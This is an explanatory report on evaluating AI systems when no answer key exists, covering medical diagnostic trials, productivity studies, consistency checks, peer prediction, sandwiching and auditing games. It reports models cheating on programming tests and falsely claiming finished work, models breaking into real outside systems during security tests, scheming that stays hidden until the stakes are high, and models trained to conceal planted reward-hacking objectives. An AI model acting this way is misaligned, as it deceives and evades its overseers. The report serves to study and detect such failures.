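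One of Hot and colleagues' examples of this design is a Dutch trial of two ways to check whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open, one using foam and ultrasound and the other using X-rays. Of 1,026 women, 143 had conflicting results, and the trial randomized 105 of them. Among women whose doctors followed the foam result, 41% had a pregnancy that led to a live birth, compared with 49% when doctors followed the X-ray. With so few disputed cases, the true difference could have been anywhere from 27 points in favor of the X-ray to 10 points in favor of the foam. Another weakness of the design is that doctors know they are treating someone whose results conflict, which may change the care they give.

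Medicine has no settled procedure for making a new test the reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found 13 that addressed how to do this. They propose a sequence of steps, the last of which is to judge whether adopting the new test would improve patient care, and they call for formal guidance.

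### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic operator Penda Health that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But patients' reports of how they felt afterward did not differ significantly between the groups.

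The error counts are expert judgments, so alone they show only that the tool moved clinicians closer to what other physicians would have done. The patients' reports are a more independent check, but even a study this large could easily miss a real benefit, because most people who visit a clinic with something like a cough will recover whatever the doctor writes down. Suppose 5% of patients at a clinic fare badly and a tenth of those cases are due to diagnostic errors. Preventing 16% of the errors would lower the rate of bad outcomes from 5% to 4.92%, and a trial would need more than a million patients in each group to detect that reliably.

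### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can recognize a good research idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models and preferred those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to those from researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, scored the papers and code.

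| Average score (1–10) | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 19 human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, 24 AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, although with 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. So the experiments removed the evidence that the AI ideas were better, but did not show that they were worse.

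Reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were too high. Without results, reviewers often assumed the method would work. Some AI ideas also called for more than anyone could deliver in three months. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this plan as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the human raters with an AI judge, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for lacking human ratings. Researchers replaced human ratings in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

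Scores before the experiments barely predicted scores afterward. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. Experts may have more foresight than these figures suggest, because noise in the reviewers' scores pulls the correlation toward zero, and with about 20 ideas in each group, it would have to reach roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. But the result does not support using experts' judgments of untested ideas as ground truth.

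The scores after the experiments are still opinions. Reviewers could use measurements to judge effectiveness, but "excitement" remained a matter of taste. The researchers' skill also affected the results, and 23 of the 66 who started did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. A newer model might also propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The study's more lasting result is that reviewers overrated untested ideas from one source much more than those from the other.

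### Faster work, as felt and as measured

People can misjudge the consequences of using AI even in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

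The tools in that trial were from early 2025 and are now far out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI made 10 of the original programmers 18% faster and the new recruits 4% faster, but neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

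A trial will underestimate the benefit of AI if programmers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is 30%, but if the programmer submits only the first 60, the measured saving will be 10%. This resembles verification bias. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective about which tasks they submitted. METR concludes that AI likely sped programmers up by more than it estimated, but that it can't determine by how much from the data.

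METR has since tried two other methods. One was a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, which asked how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work, meaning how much more useful work they produced (METR, 2026). The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard that their project hardly needs. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

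METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same AI training program. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't choose their tasks and nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot avoids the main problems of the earlier trial. But it compares two models on one task with a measurable result, so it can't show how much either model helps with work whose success is harder to define.

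A gain at one stage of the work may also shrink before it reaches anyone else. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Measuring coding activity instead of releases would therefore make AI's effect look up to six times as large.

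Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 companies. They used records of 300 million work events to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. After companies adopted AI agents, review became a bottleneck, with programmers taking longer to review code, asking for revisions more often and writing more comments. The cause could have been more code, worse code, or both. So a company can use release counts to judge whether adopting AI was worthwhile, but an evaluator can't infer from them how good the model's code was.

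### Why an outcome is an imperfect reference

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether advice was good. Suppose good advice leads to a good result 80% of the time and bad advice does 60% of the time, because many problems resolve on their own. If an evaluator treats a good result as proof of good advice, that test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 40%. When half of all advice is good, only 57% of good results follow good advice. A bad result doesn't prove the advice was bad either, since a doctor who correctly recommends an operation with a 2% risk of death will sometimes lose a patient.

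A randomized trial deals with chance and rival causes by comparing group averages. In the same example, a trial with about 80 people in each group would probably detect the difference between good and bad advice. But it would support a conclusion about following one adviser rather than another, not about any particular answer. An evaluator with 500 answers to grade would need a separate trial for each, which isn't feasible.

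The result also depends on what people do with the advice. If doctors ignore a model's correct warnings, the model will look useless because their patients will do no better than others. A model that gives dangerous advice will look harmless if doctors follow it only when they already agree. Outcomes therefore measure a model together with its users, and the result may change with a different group of users.

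Waiting for outcomes can make an evaluation's results obsolete. Meads and Davenport warn that medical technology may advance so fast that a trial's results no longer matter by the time they arrive. AI models change faster than medical scanners, so by the time researchers have followed patients for a year, developers will usually have replaced the model that advised those patients.

Someone also has to decide which outcome counts. METR's survey found different results for speed and value, and in the blood clot trial, the better method depended on whether one counted clots or harm to patients. For some questions, choosing the outcome requires answering the question itself. A government could adopt a policy based on a utilitarian argument, and researchers could measure its effects on people's well-being and freedom. But the measurements would not settle whether the argument was sound if its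 critics think well-being is not all that matters.

### When the outcome would be a catastrophe

Trial and error works when people can survive the errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers working on AI capabilities can train a model, measure its performance, adjust the training and repeat. But alignment researchers would need to learn whether a powerful AI system does serious harm when it has the opportunity. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, developers may deploy it, and the harm may be too great for anyone to correct the mistake.

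The error could also spread to later AI systems. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation helps to assess whether the next is safe, so if people wrongly judge one generation safe, its work becomes part of the evidence about its successor.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks a deployed system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that a misaligned one would have a 5% chance of causing a visible catastrophe in its first year. After a year without one, their probability that the system is misaligned should fall only from 50% to about 49%. A scheming system might also deliberately behave well until it could succeed.

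One objection to the claim that alignment has no safe feedback loop is that most misaligned behavior is far from catastrophic, so developers can learn from small failures. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite cases in which models were given impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of cases. Developers can observe these failures, change the training and check whether the rate falls, so the claim is too strong for ordinary dishonesty and carelessness.

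The argument holds better for failures that appear only when the stakes are high. Developers can't safely test whether a system that behaves well in small matters would still do so when it could seize control of something important, so they have to infer it. Falling rates of cheating could mean that the system has become more honest through training or better at avoiding detection. People who expect behavior to carry over from low stakes to high ones will find small failures and their correction very informative, but people who worry mainly about scheming will not, because a scheming system has a reason to behave differently when the stakes are high.

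### Deciding what an incident shows

Even when an AI system has done something harmful and everyone agrees on the facts, people may still have to judge whether it was misaligned. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

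Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One could instead blame the people who ran the tests, since the models were doing what they had been asked to do in what they had been told was a simulation. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so these cases are not examples of scheming. The verdict of misalignment depends on how strong the evidence of real surroundings was, how much weight the models gave it and how much caution a well-aligned model would have shown, and two reviewers reading the same records could disagree about all three.

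Anthropic was also judging its own models. A developer has an interest in calling such an incident a setup error, so Anthropic's less flattering verdict is somewhat more credible. An outside panel that classified the records without seeing that verdict would still be a better check. To estimate how often the models behave this way, an evaluator would need to know how many times a model had the same opportunity, noticed that the systems were real and stopped, as well as the number of incidents.

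## Consistency and mutual prediction between models

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions obey the rules of logic or probability, so it needs no expert, judge or outcome. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a certain AI system is scheming and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that it is scheming and will be caught. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because a system that gets caught scheming is scheming. An evaluator can therefore tell that at least one of the answers is wrong without knowing anything about the system.

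In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking answers for consistency as a way to evaluate superhuman models. A person who plays chess worse than a program can check that it gives a position and its mirror image the same chance of winning, even though they can't tell whether it has assessed the position correctly. The three researchers also found that GPT-4 often gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 100%.

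### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

To measure how serious an inconsistency is, researchers treat the model's probabilities as prices. In the scheming example, a ticket that pays $1 if the system is scheming costs 40 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is scheming and gets caught costs 50 cents. A bettor buys the first ticket and sells the second, which leaves 10 cents. The bettor keeps exactly that amount if the system isn't scheming, because neither ticket pays, or if it is caught scheming, because the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If the system schemes without being caught, the bettor collects $1, owes nothing and ends up with $1.10.

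Philosophers and economists call a set of bets that makes money whatever happens a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked:

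```
incoherence =

  the highest value, over all bets with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of
    the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of
      b₁ × (o₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ × (oₙ − pₙ)
```

Here *p* is the stated probability of an event, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock would fall slightly, 38.33% that it would rise slightly and 81.67% that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who puts a third of a dollar on each of them and a third against the combination is certain to make 1.1 cents. The smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent is the same size, and consists of raising the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the last by the same amount.

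An inconsistency therefore sets a minimum on how wrong a model is. In the scheming example, at least one of the two probabilities must be off by 5 points or more, whatever the right ones are. Answering 45% to both questions would also get a better total Brier score than the model's answers in all three possible outcomes, though by only 0.005 in two of them.

Some checks also show the direction of the error. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on texts that each had exactly one of three labels. The correct probabilities for the three labels add up to 100%, so they average 33.3%. Jev's averaged 38.0%, which means that it overestimated, on average, how likely a label was to apply. This check doesn't require knowing the correct label for any of the texts.

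### ACCoRD

ACCoRD, which supplies a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies consistency checks to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues report that it contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, written by models and filtered by automated checkers. Each constraint concerns either probabilities or an order of preference. The researchers themselves checked and approved 567 of the constraints, about 4%, and only those count toward the index.

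Checking constraints by hand matters because a faulty constraint would penalize a model for being right. Suppose a constraint assumes that the probabilities of "AI will replace most workers" and "AI will replace few workers" must add up to 100%. A model that reasonably leaves 40% for something in between would fail. So a consistency check still relies on one outside judgment, that the questions are related as the constraint assumes. People can usually make that judgment much more easily than they can answer the questions.

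A perfectly consistent model would score 100 on ACCoRD. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below that, although *LogiConBench* reports that leading models exceed 95% on older tests of logical consistency. Cooper and colleagues say that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people can't by default trust its reasoning about them. The preference constraints also test consistency on questions of value. An evaluator who has no view on whether freedom matters more than well-being can still object to a model that prefers policy A to B, B to C and C to A.

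Nobody can check whether models with high ACCoRD scores also give more accurate answers, because the correct answers are unknown. Researchers have made that comparison for forecasts.

### Consistency and forecast accuracy

Researchers can measure a forecaster's consistency immediately, but they learn its Brier score only when the questions resolve. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether consistency predicts Brier score. They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. They then used a language model to write related questions and ran ten kinds of consistency check on about a dozen forecasters, which were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with different prompts.

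The table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of the checks correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
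| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities may work best because they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that says 50% to everything will give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. But it will fail the first check in the table, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 where the forecaster says 0.5. With so few forecasters, many of them built on the same models, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be chance. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that consistency ever goes with worse forecasts.

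Some of the correlation arises because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency checks had slightly higher correlations with the Brier scores, and clearly higher ones (0.85 and 0.66) under a second measure of violations. Consistency may therefore be a better guide to forecasting skill than a general test is, but a dozen forecasters are too few to be sure.

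Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 related questions about a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. Incoherence clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score, partly because luck in the stock market affects a Brier score but not a coherence score. However, some models' training data may have covered these dates, and a model that remembered the returns would look both coherent and accurate.

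These methods can also score forecasts of events far in the future. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The model's guaranteed losses were 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day. Nobody yet knows whether consistency predicts accuracy that far ahead.

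### Consistency without accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question together with related ones, found the inconsistencies a bettor could exploit, and adjusted the forecasts to remove them. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Training a model on checks like ACCoRD's might likewise raise its score without improving its reasoning, and ACCoRD would then no longer be a good measure of how well the model reasons about conceptual questions.

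Even without such training, a model's apparent consistency depends on how the evaluator asks. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because it could make the numbers fit together. When they instead asked one question at a time and added "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", its incoherence rose. Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B for the probabilities of a statement and its negation, which should add up to 100%. The total was off by 12 percentage points on average when the model wrote the probabilities out, and by 29 points when the researchers read them from its likelihood of starting the answer with "yes" or "no". Evaluators who compare models therefore need to question them all in the same way and put related questions in separate sessions.

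A model can also be consistent and completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor could build a Dutch book against those forecasts, though anyone could make money by betting that they were false. A physicist in 1880 with a carefully worked-out theory of the aether could also have passed every consistency check.

### Peer prediction

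Evaluators can also compare the answers of different people or models. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose peer prediction, which uses each person's report to forecast another person's report and scores the forecast. Paying people to agree would work poorly, because it would give someone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

Miller and colleagues give an example with product reviews. Half of all products are well made. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the well-made ones and 45% of the others. If one buyer has a good experience, the next buyer of the same product has a 71% chance of having one too. If the first buyer has a bad experience, that chance is 54%. So even a disappointed buyer should expect the next one to be satisfied, and would say "good" if rewarded for agreeing with the next buyer.

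Under peer prediction, the organizer turns a report of "good" into a 71% forecast that the other buyer will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a 54% forecast. These forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, where lower is better (Miller and colleagues use a logarithmic score in their example). A disappointed buyer then expects 0.25 for telling the truth and 0.28 for lying, so honesty gives the better expected score, provided that the other buyer is honest.

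If all the buyers say "good" regardless of their experience, each gets a 71% forecast that comes true and a score of 0.08, while honest buyers would average 0.22. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that no buyer can score higher by changing strategy alone, even by telling the truth. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria can score at least as high as truthful ones. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that organizers can choose the scoring rule so that telling the truth scores higher than any other equilibrium.

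### The Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction, the organizer has to know probabilities like the 71% and 54% in advance. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) avoids this by asking people for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. His method gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted.

A geometry problem shows how this can favor a correct minority. It asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, because traveling around the larger circle adds a rotation, but most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. Qiu, Carroll and Allen report in slides on their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) that the problem appeared on the SAT, an American college admissions test, in 1982, and that the problem's author got the answer wrong.

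Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 3 and expect only 5% of the group to answer 4. The other 30 answer 4 but expect only 20% of the group to do so, because they see why others will wrongly answer 3. On average, people predict that 9.5% will answer 4 and 90.5% will answer 3, but the actual shares are 30% and 70%. So 4 gets the higher score, although most people chose 3.

Prelec proves that truthful answers maximize a person's expected score, even if that person expects to be in the minority. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists the assumptions, including that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, update them correctly and care only about their scores. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brands and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented,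 and the method heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize them.

When the assumptions fail, the method can reward a false belief. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and correctly predict that 10% do, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, so belief in the theory is more than three times as common as people expected. The theory gets a high score, true or not, because the majority underestimated how many people believe it.

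### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts that won't resolve for decades. The organizer asks two panels the same question and scores each forecaster on how closely they predict the other panel's median forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock have suggested it for questions about existential risk. If the panels can't communicate and each expects the other to be careful and well informed, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out what the evidence supports, since the other panel will be trying to do the same.

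The drawback is that a forecaster who knows better than the other panel still scores best by giving that panel's answer. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1%. An expert who believed the probability was 6%, but expected that median and was scored on predicting it, should have answered 1%. The scores would then have rewarded experts for understanding superforecasters, and the data would not have shown the disagreement that the tournament revealed.

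### Scoring language models by mutual prediction

In their paper, Qiu and colleagues adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, usually with several hundred words of reasoning. Another model, which they call the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read gets this score:

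```
score = log P(other answer, after reading this one) − log P(other answer, before)
```

If the expert's probability doubles, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it halves, the score is −0.69. Qiu and colleagues average the scores over all pairs of participants. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess the mistakes of people who don't, as with the rolling circle, but those people can't predict the right answer. Subtracting the second term also removes the advantage of empty agreement. If everyone always said "good", an expert who knew this could predict every report without help, and everyone would score zero.

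Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their second theorem allows those starting beliefs to differ within limits. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. But another equilibrium could give an equal reward, because if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well. A model counts as "honest" here if it reports what it believes, even if that belief is false.

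Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, hiding the known answers from the scoring system. They instructed some participants to deceive and compared peer prediction with an AI judge that rated each answer directly. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

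The scores also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model regained most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Other results are less encouraging. In one setting with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher once they made up at least half of the group, though using a smaller expert reduced this problem. The choice of expert also mattered a great deal in a separate experiment, where the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while a 7-billion-parameter judge achieved 0.24. An evaluator would need some questions with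 known answers to pick a suitable expert.

The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, which would weaken the theorems' guarantee. The low correlation in the humanities is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method on philosophical arguments, which have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics. The models were also small or old, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would behave.

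### Discoveries and shared mistakes

A model that knows something no other model knows may get no credit for it, a weakness that expert panels share. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report information it knows won't help predict anyone else's answer. They propose using a large and varied group of models to address both this problem and collusion, but they aren't satisfied that it solves either.

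Mutual prediction also can't reveal an error that everyone makes. If all 100 people say that the circle rotates three times, and all predict that everyone will say so, the answer is exactly as common as they expected, so nothing looks wrong. AI models may be especially prone to shared errors because developers train them on much of the same text.

Disagreement between two models is more informative about their errors than agreement is. If they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so together they have made at least 20 errors, and one of them has made at least 10. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

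## Withheld and planted answers: how the substitutes are tested

Counting disagreements between models gives a minimum number of errors, but measuring an error rate requires the correct answers. Researchers therefore test a substitute on questions whose answers they know. They can withhold the answers from everyone taking part, as in the debate experiments, or plant an answer, for example by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking auditors to find it. Either way, they have to assume that the substitute will work about as well on questions nobody can check.

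### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice from a language model, and doctors would judge how well they did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if a model knew more than any human, except that experts can check their work.

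Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

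| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than the people or the model did alone, but they were overconfident, which nobody would have known without the answer key. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were right.

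Participants also saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked, an advantage that people supervising a model on questions without verifiable answers would lack. This probably made little difference, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each of the two groups of five, because both did far better than the others without help and outperformed the model. Sandwiching requires non-experts, but excluding people after seeing their scores makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

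Sandwiching stops being possible once no expert is better than the model. Cotra expects that a method that has worked in several fields, and for people of different abilities, would probably keep working as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That is reasonable for a small step, but it gives less reason to trust the method after a large one. A commenter on Cotra's essay pointed out a more immediate problem for philosophy, which is that people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice but not on those for judging what is good. Researchers running a sandwiching experiment on ethics would therefore have to decide whose verdicts to use as the answer key.

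### Methods that do without labels for the hard questions

Some methods try to get true answers from a model without anyone judging the hard questions. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train the model on easy questions with known answers and hope that the training carries over to hard ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no known answers. They look for a way to label statements true or false that is coherent according to the model, and use those labels as the answers. For example, contradictory statements should get opposite labels.

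Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look too good. They built new datasets around three difficulties that real questions are likely to present:

- **Something may stand out more than the truth.** They paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then added a distraction to one of the two at random, such as a character who agrees with it, extra punctuation or a change of tense. They also used political statements that a method could sort by accuracy or by political leaning, and online comments that it could sort by toxicity or by sexual explicitness.
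- **Nearly all the training examples may have the same answer.** Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to learn from. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands and made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe.
- **Some questions may have no answer the model can give.** They mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics.

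The researchers tried prompting methods, including one in which the model labels examples and then learns from its own labels. They also tried probes, which look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. In other tests, they combined many probes or mixed unsupervised training with training on easy questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and kept the correct answers for scoring.

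The agreeing character lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and tense by less than 2. When the question was whether political statements were accurate, the labels from almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only some combinations of probes avoided this, and they failed on the comments, where they tracked toxicity when the question was about sexual explicitness.

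For the computer commands, Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger exceeded 75%. It reached 87% with the larger model but 67% with the smaller one. On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised probes did worse than usual when every training solution was right, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

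No method was much more confident about mathematics than about political values. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the self-labeling method ended up marking every politically liberal answer correct. Some other methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The researchers acknowledge that this second failure is partly a product of the artificial dataset.

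None of the techniques worked reliably on all three challenges. The models are old, and the researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, so newer techniques may do better. But without an answer key, an evaluator might not notice these failures. Labels that follow political leaning can be as orderly as labels that follow the truth. Someone who used such a method to pick out sound philosophical arguments might instead get the ones written in an academic style.

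### Audits of models with a planted objective

Nobody can directly check whether an ordinary model has a hidden objective, but researchers can train a model to have one. In 2025, Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known problem and other teams try to find it. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

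Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. The agent found the objective planted by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and it tended to get stuck on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

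Sheshadri and colleagues created a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or presenting faked solutions to impossible programming problems. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of text.

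The way researchers planted a behavior strongly affected how often the agent found it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. A developer who tested an auditing method only on the easier group would overestimate how well it works.

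These success rates resemble sensitivity and don't measure specificity. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent could make ten guesses about each one and succeeded if any was right. An auditor that raised many false alarms could therefore still do well on this test.

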